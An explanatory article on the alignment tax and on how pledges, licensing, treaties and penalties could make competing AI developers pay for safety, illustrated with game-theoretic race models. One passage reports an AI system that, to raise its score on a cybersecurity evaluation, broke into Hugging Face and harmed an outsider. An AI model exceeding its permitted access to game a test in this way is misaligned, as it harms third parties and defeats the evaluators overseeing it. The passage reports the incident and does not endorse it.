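# Regulation, treaties and industry coordination as means of sustaining an alignment tax

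## What an alignment tax is and why rivals avoid paying it

An alignment tax is the extra money, computing power or time needed to make an AI system safe, or the performance lost in doing so. Alignment here means getting a system to try to do what the people responsible for it want. Despite the name, no government collects the tax. Some researchers call it a "safety tax" instead.

The tax becomes a policy issue when several developers compete. A company that accepts the tax alone may lose customers or its technical lead to rivals. Proposed remedies include voluntary pledges, licensing laws, control over the chips needed to train AI, and an agreement between the United States and China. All are meant to get every serious competitor to accept the same tax, so that none falls behind by doing so.

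### Origin of the idea

According to Wiktionary, the term "alignment tax" first appears in a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. An AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants may be less competent than one that does not, and Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

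Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, described the alignment tax mainly as time. He argued that an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) needs extra code and testing, and that its builders cannot do everything the fastest way. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than one-in-four chance of success, while the other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky expected the careful project to need at least 50% more time, or two more years if that is less. He supported this figure by analogy with other engineering. NASA, for instance, has written almost bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. Nobody had built either kind of AI system, so the figure is a judgement about difficult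 projects in general.

Christiano described two ways to deal with the tax. Researchers can reduce it by finding safe methods that work about as well as unsafe ones. Most of *Current work in AI alignment* (Christiano, 2020), the published version of the talk, covers this approach. Or people can get developers to pay the tax through persuasion, agreements or law. When Christiano posted the talk's main diagram as *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, commented that one part of AI policy is improving the ability to pay such technical taxes. Regulation, treaties and industry pacts belong to that part. They still depend on the technical work, because a smaller tax takes a weaker rule to sustain.

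### Performance, development and time

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. His examples come from the period of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so the amounts are out of date, but the categories still apply.

A performance tax is the drop in a model's performance caused by aligning it. While training InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, OpenAI saw scores fall on some tests of question answering and translation. It recovered most of the loss by mixing in the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on. Leike proposed expressing such losses as the extra computing an aligned model needs, when used, to match the unaligned one. If it must answer every question twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of tasks, Leike put the tax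 at 40%, although counting only the three additional answers gives 30%.

The development tax is what alignment work costs in researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who rate a model's answers. Leike roughly guessed that this work on InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of the expense did not depend on the model's size, so the same work would be a smaller share of the cost of a more expensive model.

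Time to deployment is the time between having a trained model and having one aligned well enough to release. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but OpenAI could later do it in about three because it already had the tools and data. Leike warned against assuming that this improvement will continue, since existing techniques will at some point be inadequate for more capable models and developers will have to build new ones.

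### From no tax to an impossible one

The alignment tax can range from zero to the loss of everything that makes a system useful. If the tax is zero, a developer has no commercial reason to release an unaligned system. At the other extreme, alignment is impossible in practice, and the choice is between an unsafe system and none. A law requiring alignment would then amount to a ban, and governments would have to enforce it as one.

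Researchers have disputed where real models fall in this range since 2021, when Askell and colleagues carried out what *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats as the first study of the tax. They concluded that the tax on larger models was not significant. The question reopened with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one such model on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. Before this training, the model averaged 63.4% on three tests of mathematics and science and gave harmful answers to 60.4% of harmful questions. Training on examples with long written reasoning reduced harmful answers to 30.8% and the test average to 56.3%. Training on examples with a short, fixed refusal reduced harmful answers to 0.8%, but the test average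 fell to 32.5%, below that of the ordinary model from which the reasoning model had been made. The training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the development tax was trivial and nearly all of the tax was lost performance.

Better methods have since removed most of that loss. Training changes a model in many small steps. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the direction of each safety step with the direction that would improve reasoning, and subtracts any conflicting part before changing the model. The tax on reasoning scores was about zero, with the average across five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge changing by +1.5, −0.7 and +0.5 points in models of three sizes.

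Some of the tax had reappeared as needless refusals. Sun and colleagues also gave their middle-sized model harmless questions that look suspicious. The untreated model refused about 5% of them. The safety-trained version (apparently the one with the good reasoning scores, since its safety results match) refused 48%, and further training against needless refusals reduced this to 22%. Averages can also hide how the tax varies between languages. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines the tax as the probability that an unaligned model's answer is judged more helpful than the aligned model's, and calculates it separately for each language, with English as the baseline.

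*The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further and argues that a significant tax on safe advanced AI looks increasingly unlikely. InstructGPT gives that view some support, because people on average preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But all of these results concern teaching a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They don't measure the resources needed for security, long testing before release, or aligning systems whose work people can no longer easily judge. If a large tax remains, it is more likely to consist of extra time and computing power than lower test scores.

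### Why one developer's safety spending helps everyone

Suppose a company holds back a finished model for three months to find out whether the model would sabotage the systems it works on. The company alone loses three months of sales, but it gets only a small share of the benefit, because everyone is safer, including people who will never buy the product and the owners of competing firms.

Rivals' choices give the company further reason to skip the check. If they skip it, one of their models may cause the disaster anyway, so the company's three-month delay adds little safety. If they all run it, the company can skip its own, keep most of the protection and reach customers first. Skipping therefore looks better to each company whatever the others do, although all of them might prefer that everyone run the check. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The fit is not exact in formal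 models of the race, where a developer that expects to suffer in the disaster has some reason of its own to be careful.

Companies will do some safety work without a rule requiring it, because their customers want it. Most of OpenAI's customers, for example, preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size. The tax that rivals avoid comes from the safety work customers don't demand, especially precautions against harm to outsiders.

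Leike argued that companies in a highly competitive market cannot sustain a significant remaining tax unless someone enforces universal standards. He thought even a 10% tax might be too much where customers can easily switch to another model. As an example, he cited OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and which fewer people adopted. He noted that the products also differed in other ways, so the case is weak evidence that the safeguards reduced adoption. Even without rivals, a company would lose revenue for every day it kept willing customers waiting.

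Company leaders describe their position in similar terms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay on AI risk in January 2026. According to Quartz's summary, its thesis is that the prize is too great for anyone inside the race to be trusted to slow it. In July an AI system, acting on its own to raise its score on a cybersecurity evaluation, harmed an outsider by breaking into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

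In the same week, more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Signing took little effort, and the statement commits no company to stop anything. Still, the signatories requested tools that would work on all companies at once, which is what one would expect from people who would accept the tax if their rivals did.

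### The competitors in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. Other American companies, including Meta and xAI, compete with them but are somewhat behind. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. They mostly release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The best of these are some months behind the leading American models.

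The leading companies are all under American jurisdiction, so a single American law could bind them all. It would not directly bind the Chinese developers, and no government can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

### What a remedy has to achieve

Whether a pledge, law or treaty can make these competitors pay depends on four tests:

1. Whom does it cover? A rule that misses one serious competitor gives the rest a reason to resist it. AI development and customers may also move to the developers it misses, an effect called leakage.
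2. Can outsiders see a breach? Anyone can check whether a company has published a safety report. How the company used its chips last month is much harder to establish.
3. What does a breach cost? The answer may be a fine, the loss of a market or of access to chips, or only some embarrassment.
4. How large a tax can it hold in place? This follows largely from the other answers. A certain fine of $10 million will not by itself keep a company to a precaution that costs it $1 billion.

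No single unit suits every alignment tax. Audits, staff and fines can be measured in money, but safety research is more naturally measured as a share of a developer's compute, meaning its chips and the processing time on them. Percentages can mislead, as Leike showed with the example of AI systems that do alignment research. If that research would take 1% of the cost of developing a new model, and requiring the AI researchers to be aligned adds a tax of 1,000%, the research still takes only 11% of that cost. Because these systems do not compete for customers, even a tenfold or hundredfold performance tax on them might be acceptable.

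The remaining unit is months of delay. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) uses it to rank scenarios by the political will behind them. Strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work, and backing from the US government allows one to three years. A leading company acting alone can use only its own lead, which is two to nine months. With less support than that, a small team inside a company gets limited compute and no pause. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, but they show that the tax developers can sustain may vary widely with the number of parties that agree to it.

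How much a delay hurts a company depends on how close its nearest competitor is, so months of delay can't be converted into money at a fixed rate. A three-month wait leaves a company with a nine-month lead still in front, but it uses up the whole lead of a company that is three months ahead.

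## When rivals would pay for safety and when they need a penalty

Competition over safety stops being a prisoner's dilemma when a company that skips the alignment tax is likely enough to cause a disaster that would ruin it. The company will then accept the tax out of self-interest, or at least as long as its rivals do. Whether competitors need a penalty or only assurance about each other depends on how large the risk is, how much business a careful company loses, and how soon it would notice that a rival had skipped the tax.

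### A two-firm example

In this invented example, two firms sell competing AI systems, and proper safety work costs each of them 1. If both pay this tax, each earns 9. If both skip it, each earns 10. If only one skips it, that firm gets to market first and earns 14, while the other earns 3. Each firm that skips the work also creates an independent chance p of a disaster that wipes out both firms' earnings. If one firm skips, it therefore keeps its 14 with probability 1 − p, and if both skip, each keeps its 10 with probability (1 − p)².

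A firm's expected earnings are then:

| The firm | Its rival | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pays | pays | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| skips | pays | 12.6 | 7 | 2.8 |
| pays | skips | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| skips | skips | 8.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

At p = 0.1, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by skipping safety whether its rival pays for it or not, but they earn 8.1 each if both skip and 9 each if both pay. If the rival pays, skipping remains the more profitable choice until p reaches about 0.36.

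From that point to p = 0.7, a firm does best by copying its rival. Both paying and both skipping are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its choice alone. At p = 0.5, two firms that both skip expect 2.5 each, compared with 9 if both paid, but the first to start paying would get only 1.5. They need a way to switch together, but not necessarily a fine. Above 0.7, paying is best whatever the rival does.

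If the risk p is below about 0.05, each firm earns more when both skip than when both pay, so neither has a reason to want a common rule. People outside the firms may still want one, because they would also suffer in the disaster.

### How large the penalty must be

At p = 0.1, a firm whose rival pays gains 3.6 by skipping (12.6 − 9), so an expected penalty above 3.6 makes it stable for both to pay. Both might still skip if the expected penalty is below 5.4, because a firm whose rival skips gains that much by skipping too (8.1 − 2.7). Above 5.4, paying is best whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if the regulator detects half of all breaches, the fine must exceed 7.2 for both paying to be stable and 10.8 for paying to be best whatever the rival does.

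These amounts are several times the tax, which is 1, because most of what a firm gains by skipping safety work is business taken from its rival. A fine equal to the cost of that work would therefore be far too small.

A firm can also pay only so much in fines. If both firms skip, each earns 10, which is less than the 10.8 fine. If the regulator catches only a quarter of breaches, even the smaller fine must rise to 14.4, which is more than a lone skipper earns. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made a similar point about liability in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, arguing that a company that can lose no more than it owns may give too little weight to catastrophic failures. Where detection is poor, a regulator probably needs better inspection or a penalty other than money, such as barring the offender from the market.

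The arithmetic also holds only if someone collects the fine before the disaster. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proposed that developers deposit capital before they deploy an advanced system and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification, whether or not any harm follows. In Tan's two-player model, the deposit that fully corrects the incentive is twice one player's loss from the disaster. Tan accepted that nobody could post that much against a global catastrophe and regarded smaller deposits as a partial deterrent.

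### More rivals and more knowledge of them

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of an AI race, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety directly reduces performance, since a team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

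Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n, so it loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss at s = μ/(en), and if that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting precautions, and safety falls.

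Now let every team know every capability. The leading team's safety then depends only on Δ, its margin over the runner-up. The runner-up could overtake by cutting its own precautions, and this becomes worthwhile once the leader's safety exceeds Δ/e. The leader therefore stops there, and a leader with a close rival takes hardly any precautions. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

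| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams to a race doesn't always make it more dangerous. If teams know only their own capability, and capability affects who wins much more than risk-taking does, then only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

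The harm from knowing about rivals also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) modelled races in which the weaker competitor could win by luck. Public knowledge of capabilities was then more dangerous than private knowledge only in races where small differences in performance largely decide the winner. In other races, the benefit when competitors learned they were far apart and relaxed outweighed the harm when they learned they were close.

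### Racing and pacing when firms can respond

The teams in that model choose their level of safety once, but real developers can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether this is enough to make profit-seeking firms restrain themselves.

The model has two firms, each choosing a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, never falls as that firm moves further above the threshold, and usually rises. A firm's profit grows at rate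 α when it develops at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

The alignment tax here is the speed a firm loses by staying exactly on the threshold. The firm develops at speed g instead of 1, so the tax is 1 − g.

Under the racing strategy, a firm always develops at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race for a while and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Firms that are level race if they are below the threshold, advance at speed g if they are on it, and pause if they are moderately above it. If they are far above it, they race, because a long pause would sacrifice too much growth while leaving them exposed to the hazard. Firms that have waited too long may therefore no longer want to slow down.

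To compare the strategies, Fudenberg and Koh convert the changing hazard of a race into an effective hazard: the constant hazard at which a race starting from the threshold would be worth the same amount. Call it λ, and let r be the rate at which firms discount future profits. For each unit of current profit, joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), while joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). Racing is worth no more than pacing when

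λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth the firms get from racing together. Joint restraint pays once the hazard is at least that large. There are three regions:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium keeps the firms on the threshold permanently.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows, because the danger it avoids outweighs the growth it gives up.

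In one example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which places the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, inside the middle region. For two firms level on the threshold, pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.345, so both would be 16% better off pacing. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races has no reason to slow first, because it gets 0.340 if it slows until the rival catches up and 0.345 if it keeps racing.

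In the middle region, the firms would face a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once. Because they choose repeatedly, each can punish the other for racing. Both pace until either one races, and then both race forever. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain pacing whenever both firms value pacing at least as much as racing.

In the low-hazard region, both firms prefer to race, so neither would gain from a pact. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profit, and they note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would pace more readily. The public has far more to lose than two companies' profits, so there is probably a wide range of hazards at which the public would want pacing and the firms would not. In that range, pacing would depend entirely on the penalty.

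Faster safety research also helps. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2, so with a constant hazard the firms will restrain themselves even when the danger is much smaller. Greater patience has a similar effect when the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, but it doesn't change the cutoffs when the hazard is constant.

Company leaders have described preferences that fit the middle region. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. A firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a pause by everyone to a race, so these remarks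 don't show whether the companies need a penalty or only assurance that their rivals will pause.

### Hidden models

The threat of a renewed race deters a firm from abandoning pacing only if its rival would soon notice. Developers can use a new model internally well before they release it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag L between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm that stops pacing can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival reacts. Even if the rival races from then on, the firm keeps its lead and the higher profits that come with it.

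Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails at any lag, and above the upper one it survives any lag. Between them, it survives only up to a maximum lag, which depends heavily on the hazard. With the values of α, β, r and g above and a constant hazard, the maximum is about 0.6 units of the model's time at a hazard of 0.9 and about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. These units don't correspond to months, but the ratio shows that pacing can survive much less secrecy when the danger only just justifies it.

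Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, and mention METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. This verification works without a fine, by shortening the time in which a firm could profit from cheating.

### How far the assumptions hold

Models with two firms simplify the real race, which has more than two serious competitors. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can never restart, and one of its results extends to any number of firms. Competition pushes the technology no further than a certain level, because each firm that stops there knows the others will see it and stop too. This result requires every firm to see immediately when another stops. When there are more firms, each also considers a smaller share of the common hazard when it chooses its speed.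 *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates this effect.

Nobody can measure p or λ for a real AI system. As Askell and colleagues argued, overconfident companies may spend too little on safety, and regulators who cannot assess the risk may be too strict or too lenient. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) shows the harm of being too strict. In its model, a careless developer works s times as fast as a careful one but risks losing everything with probability p. When the prize is near, developers do better collectively by being careful if p exceeds 1 − 1/s, but imitating successful rivals leads them to be careful only if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If a careless developer is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. A penalty helps only when p is between the two. Above 0.78 it is unnecessary, and below 0.33 it prevents risks that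 are worth taking, at least if one counts only the benefits and losses in the model.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models careful developers who can slow a careless rival by giving up some of their own speed. Severe enough punishment could make careful behaviour prevail throughout the middle range, but it could also reduce useful innovation. Rewards that sped up careful developers avoided that problem in several of the cases studied.

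Uncertainty about the hazard makes it harder to decide whether to regulate than to enforce the rules. In the two-firm example, the penalty needed to make paying the tax the best choice is largest, at 7, when p is zero. A regulator that imposes an expected penalty above 7 can therefore be confident of compliance without knowing p, but it still needs an estimate of p to judge whether the tax is worth imposing.

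**Shared beliefs about risk.** Suppose one firm in the example believes that p is 0.5, the other believes it is 0.1, and each knows the other's view. The less worried firm skips whatever its rival does. The more worried firm knows this and expects 1.5 from paying and 2.5 from skipping, so it skips too. One sceptical firm is enough to prevent joint payment, and the penalty has to be large enough to make that firm pay.

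Distrust of a rival's competence can be even worse. In Tan's model, a player who thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80% has an extra incentive to deploy first, equal to a tenth of the loss from a disaster. This incentive grows with the size of the disaster the player fears.

Tan is also more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh, concluding that a disaster both players would suffer deters neither of them, however large it is. The expected loss is the same whether a player deploys first or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. This result depends on Tan's assumption that waiting does not reduce the danger, because the rival would deploy an equally unsafe system anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader's pause does reduce the danger. Tan's assumption seems closer to the truth for a company level with a rival that will not stop,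 while Fudenberg and Koh's seems closer for a company with a lead of several months.

*Racing to Ruin* also examines what happens when a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. If the average delay is too long, racing forever becomes an equilibrium and disaster is certain. Faster detection normally helps, but it can backfire when each firm suspects that the other might never stop. A firm then loses little by racing until it sees that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. In one example with very low trust, speeding up detection first destroys an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. Detection must then become about four times faster still before a firm is willing to stop first.

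Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals can be dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh mostly found that it helps, but they considered different kinds of information. A firm that knows how capable a rival is knows how much safety it must sacrifice to stay ahead, whereas a firm that knows whether the rival is keeping to an agreed pace can respond if it isn't. Inspectors who report compliance without publishing each company's technical progress could provide much of the benefit with less of the danger, although a rule about pace is hard to check without any measure of capability.

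## What a rule binding every developer would change

A common rule could slow AI development far more than one company could by holding back alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, estimates the difference. Fudenberg and Koh addressed a different question, which was when firms would slow down voluntarily.

In the model, three developers each divide their compute among customers, research into more capable models, and safety research. They race through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research and 5% into safety research. The period then lasts 18 months, with a 75% probability of a catastrophe such as a loss of control over AI. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions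 taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's results are the differences between this race and development under a common rule.

Delay reduces the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. In the model, a year of that research at the 5% share cuts the danger of every later system to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower developer spends more months exposed at each stage, but it knows more about safety when it reaches the most dangerous stages.

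### How much delay a cut in research buys

Halving capability research comes nowhere near doubling the takeoff period. Progress depends on the square root of research compute, so the second half of a research budget adds less than the first. Compute also doubles every six months whatever the developer does, so a slower developer has more of it at each later stage. If x is the percentage of compute that goes to capability research and T is the length of the period in months, then

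2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

At x = 50, this gives the assumed 18 months. At x = 25, the square root is 1.41 and the right-hand side is 3.59, so T is 22.1 months. Giving up half of all capability research therefore buys about four months. A delay of years requires a developer to give up nearly all of it, as the results show:

| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
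|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The rule in the last row sets the share that maximises the three companies' combined expected value, which is a cut of more than 99.8%. Development still finishes because compute grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, and 0.06% of it is then more than the developer's entire compute at the start. Gan leaves out the benefits of faster progress to customers and the losses to everyone else in a catastrophe, so the public might prefer a faster or slower pace.

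The alignment tax under the unlimited rule is 51 months. The 12-month version imposes less than a quarter of that tax and achieves about 40% of the unlimited rule's reduction in risk.

### The prize and the shared danger

The developers race for two reasons. First, half of the industry's future value goes to the one developer that wins commercial leadership, and arriving early improves a developer's odds. A developer with a one-year head start on two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. Second, a catastrophe at one company would destroy the future earnings of all three, but each company counts only its own loss.

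Gan combines these forces into a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. Arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% of a developer's expected value because profits come sooner, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize improve. Since the developer counts only a third of the harm its speed does, a month's delay must reduce the industry's cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period) by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule, the hurdle falls to 0.25 points because the companies count all of the harm and nobody's odds change when they all slow down together.

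Removing either force alone would slow the race considerably. If arriving first brought no advantage, developers would put 0.33% of compute into capability research and the probability of catastrophe would be 12%. If the contest remained but each developer counted all the harm from its own research, they would put in 3.1% and the probability would be 33%. A perfect liability law would have roughly this second effect, so in the model it would leave the risk more than five times as high as a common rule would.

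### Requiring safety work without limiting speed

In the model, requiring a minimum of safety research works much less well if regulators leave the pace of capability research to the companies. If every developer must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe in a race falls from 75% to 53.6%. If developers must also keep to a common limit on capability research, the probability is 4.1%.

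The gain is small partly because safer systems make speed less dangerous, and the developers respond by racing harder, raising capability research from 50% of compute to 75%. With the other 25% going to safety, no compute is left to serve customers, which no real company would accept. This can happen in the model because it leaves out income from customers during the race, so it probably exaggerates how much harder developers would race.

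More productive safety research has a similar effect. If each month of research yielded 25% more knowledge, the risk at an unchanged speed would fall to 63%, but the developers would speed up and bring it back to 66%. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary pledge that covers safety audits but not speed.

### When one developer holds back

Gan also fixes one developer's research share and lets the other two respond:

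| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe if one holds back | Catastrophe if all use that share | Part of the common rule's benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The rivals slow down a little. With one competitor nearly out of the contest, each of the other two is more likely to win and gains less from extra speed. If the prize were smaller, they could speed up instead. Most of the benefit comes from reducing the restrained developer's own third of the danger. Even if its rivals had stayed at 50%, the probability would have fallen to about 61%.

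By the model's formulas, a developer that alone keeps to 0.06% finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to about 1%. A voluntary promise by all three developers to use 0.06% would not hold either, because each would gain by breaking it.

### Publishing every finding

Even without a limit on research, the developers would choose the coordinated pace if they all published every capability finding immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, so the contest would disappear. One company's research would also bring all three forward equally, so its benefit from arriving sooner would be diluted as much as its share of the danger. The company would therefore give the two the same relative weight as they have under a common rule.

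Actual publication falls well short of this. A company that delays publication has a head start until it publishes, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race on that part. Foreign competitors can read the findings too. Releasing a finished model for download also reveals less than publishing all the research behind it. The result is therefore more useful as an explanation of why secrecy intensifies the race than as a policy.

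### A rival outside the rule

The 69-month figure is based on the assumption that no serious competitor is outside the rule. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), adds a foreign rival that keeps racing. If the leading country's developers use the 0.06% share, the rival overtakes them after about 13.6 months.

They would need a share of at least 0.85% to stay ahead until they finish, and the probability of a catastrophe somewhere in the world would then be 72%. A common share of 2.5% minimizes that probability, at 57%, and more than half of the remaining risk comes from the rival. A national rule can still reduce the risk, but it sustains a far smaller delay than a rule that binds every developer.

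### What the estimates depend on

The most important assumption is that safety research keeps working. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, another figure from the AI Futures Project's example. Knowledge accumulates at a steady rate for as long as the period lasts. After 69 months, it has reduced the danger of any given system to about 0.3% of what it would be without safety research. If researchers ran out of useful ideas after two or three years, the later part of the delay would achieve much less. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only lengthen the exposure to risk, and even a common rule would not slow anyone.

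The benefit also depends on the starting risk. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule sets capability research at 0.72% of compute, which makes the takeoff period about 48 months and lowers the risk to 3.8%. That is still a large reduction, but it is 21 percentage points instead of 69. Assuming a takeoff period of 36 months at full speed affects the result less. The common rule then extends the period to 84 months and leaves a risk of about 4%.

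Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would settle on 50% research, but no strength produces that result if the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months. A shorter period packs the same danger into fewer months, so hurrying through them avoids more exposure and 50% is no longer a stable choice. With the contest at its original strength, developers facing a 9- or 12-month period race as hard as the model allows.

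The fit also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because impatience and the uncounted harm to rivals are then enough to push developers past 50% without any contest. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, put the median risk at 5 to 10%. Those surveys did not ask about a race at full speed, which should be riskier, but someone who accepts their figures has little reason to rely on this model's split between prize and shared danger.

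### Changing the price of compute

A government might find it easier to change what compute costs than to check how each developer uses it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied whether this would make a race safer. In their model, each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance improves its chance of winning, and a disaster costs every developer something. The two kinds of spending produce:

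- performance = B × (compute for performance)^β
- safety = A × (compute for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 4 is a probability of 80%. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly results improve with extra compute. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it becomes more capable. At θ = 1, a 1% improvement in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 1% unless the developer spends more on safety.

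If compute becomes cheaper and a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19% if θ is 0.5 and worsen by 16% if θ is 1.5. For identical developers, cheaper compute makes the race safer when θ is below α/β and more dangerous when θ is above it. Jensen and colleagues noted that researchers know much less about how safety improves with compute than about how performance does, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain for real systems.

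A discount for one developer also has mixed effects. If it is so large that rivals can hardly compete, the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend heavily on safety, and the probability of disaster approaches zero. This assumes that the developer wants better performance only to beat its rivals. A smaller discount can make disaster more likely, because rivals neglect safety to keep up. Where capable systems are much harder to make safe, a modest discount does less harm if it goes to the more productive developer, but no discount can be better still.

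Helping the most cautious developer does not reliably improve safety either. It usually does if the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, at least when only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If the two differ only moderately, the discount may do more to make the rival reckless than to make the cautious developer safer. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many combinations of values, but did not prove that they always hold.

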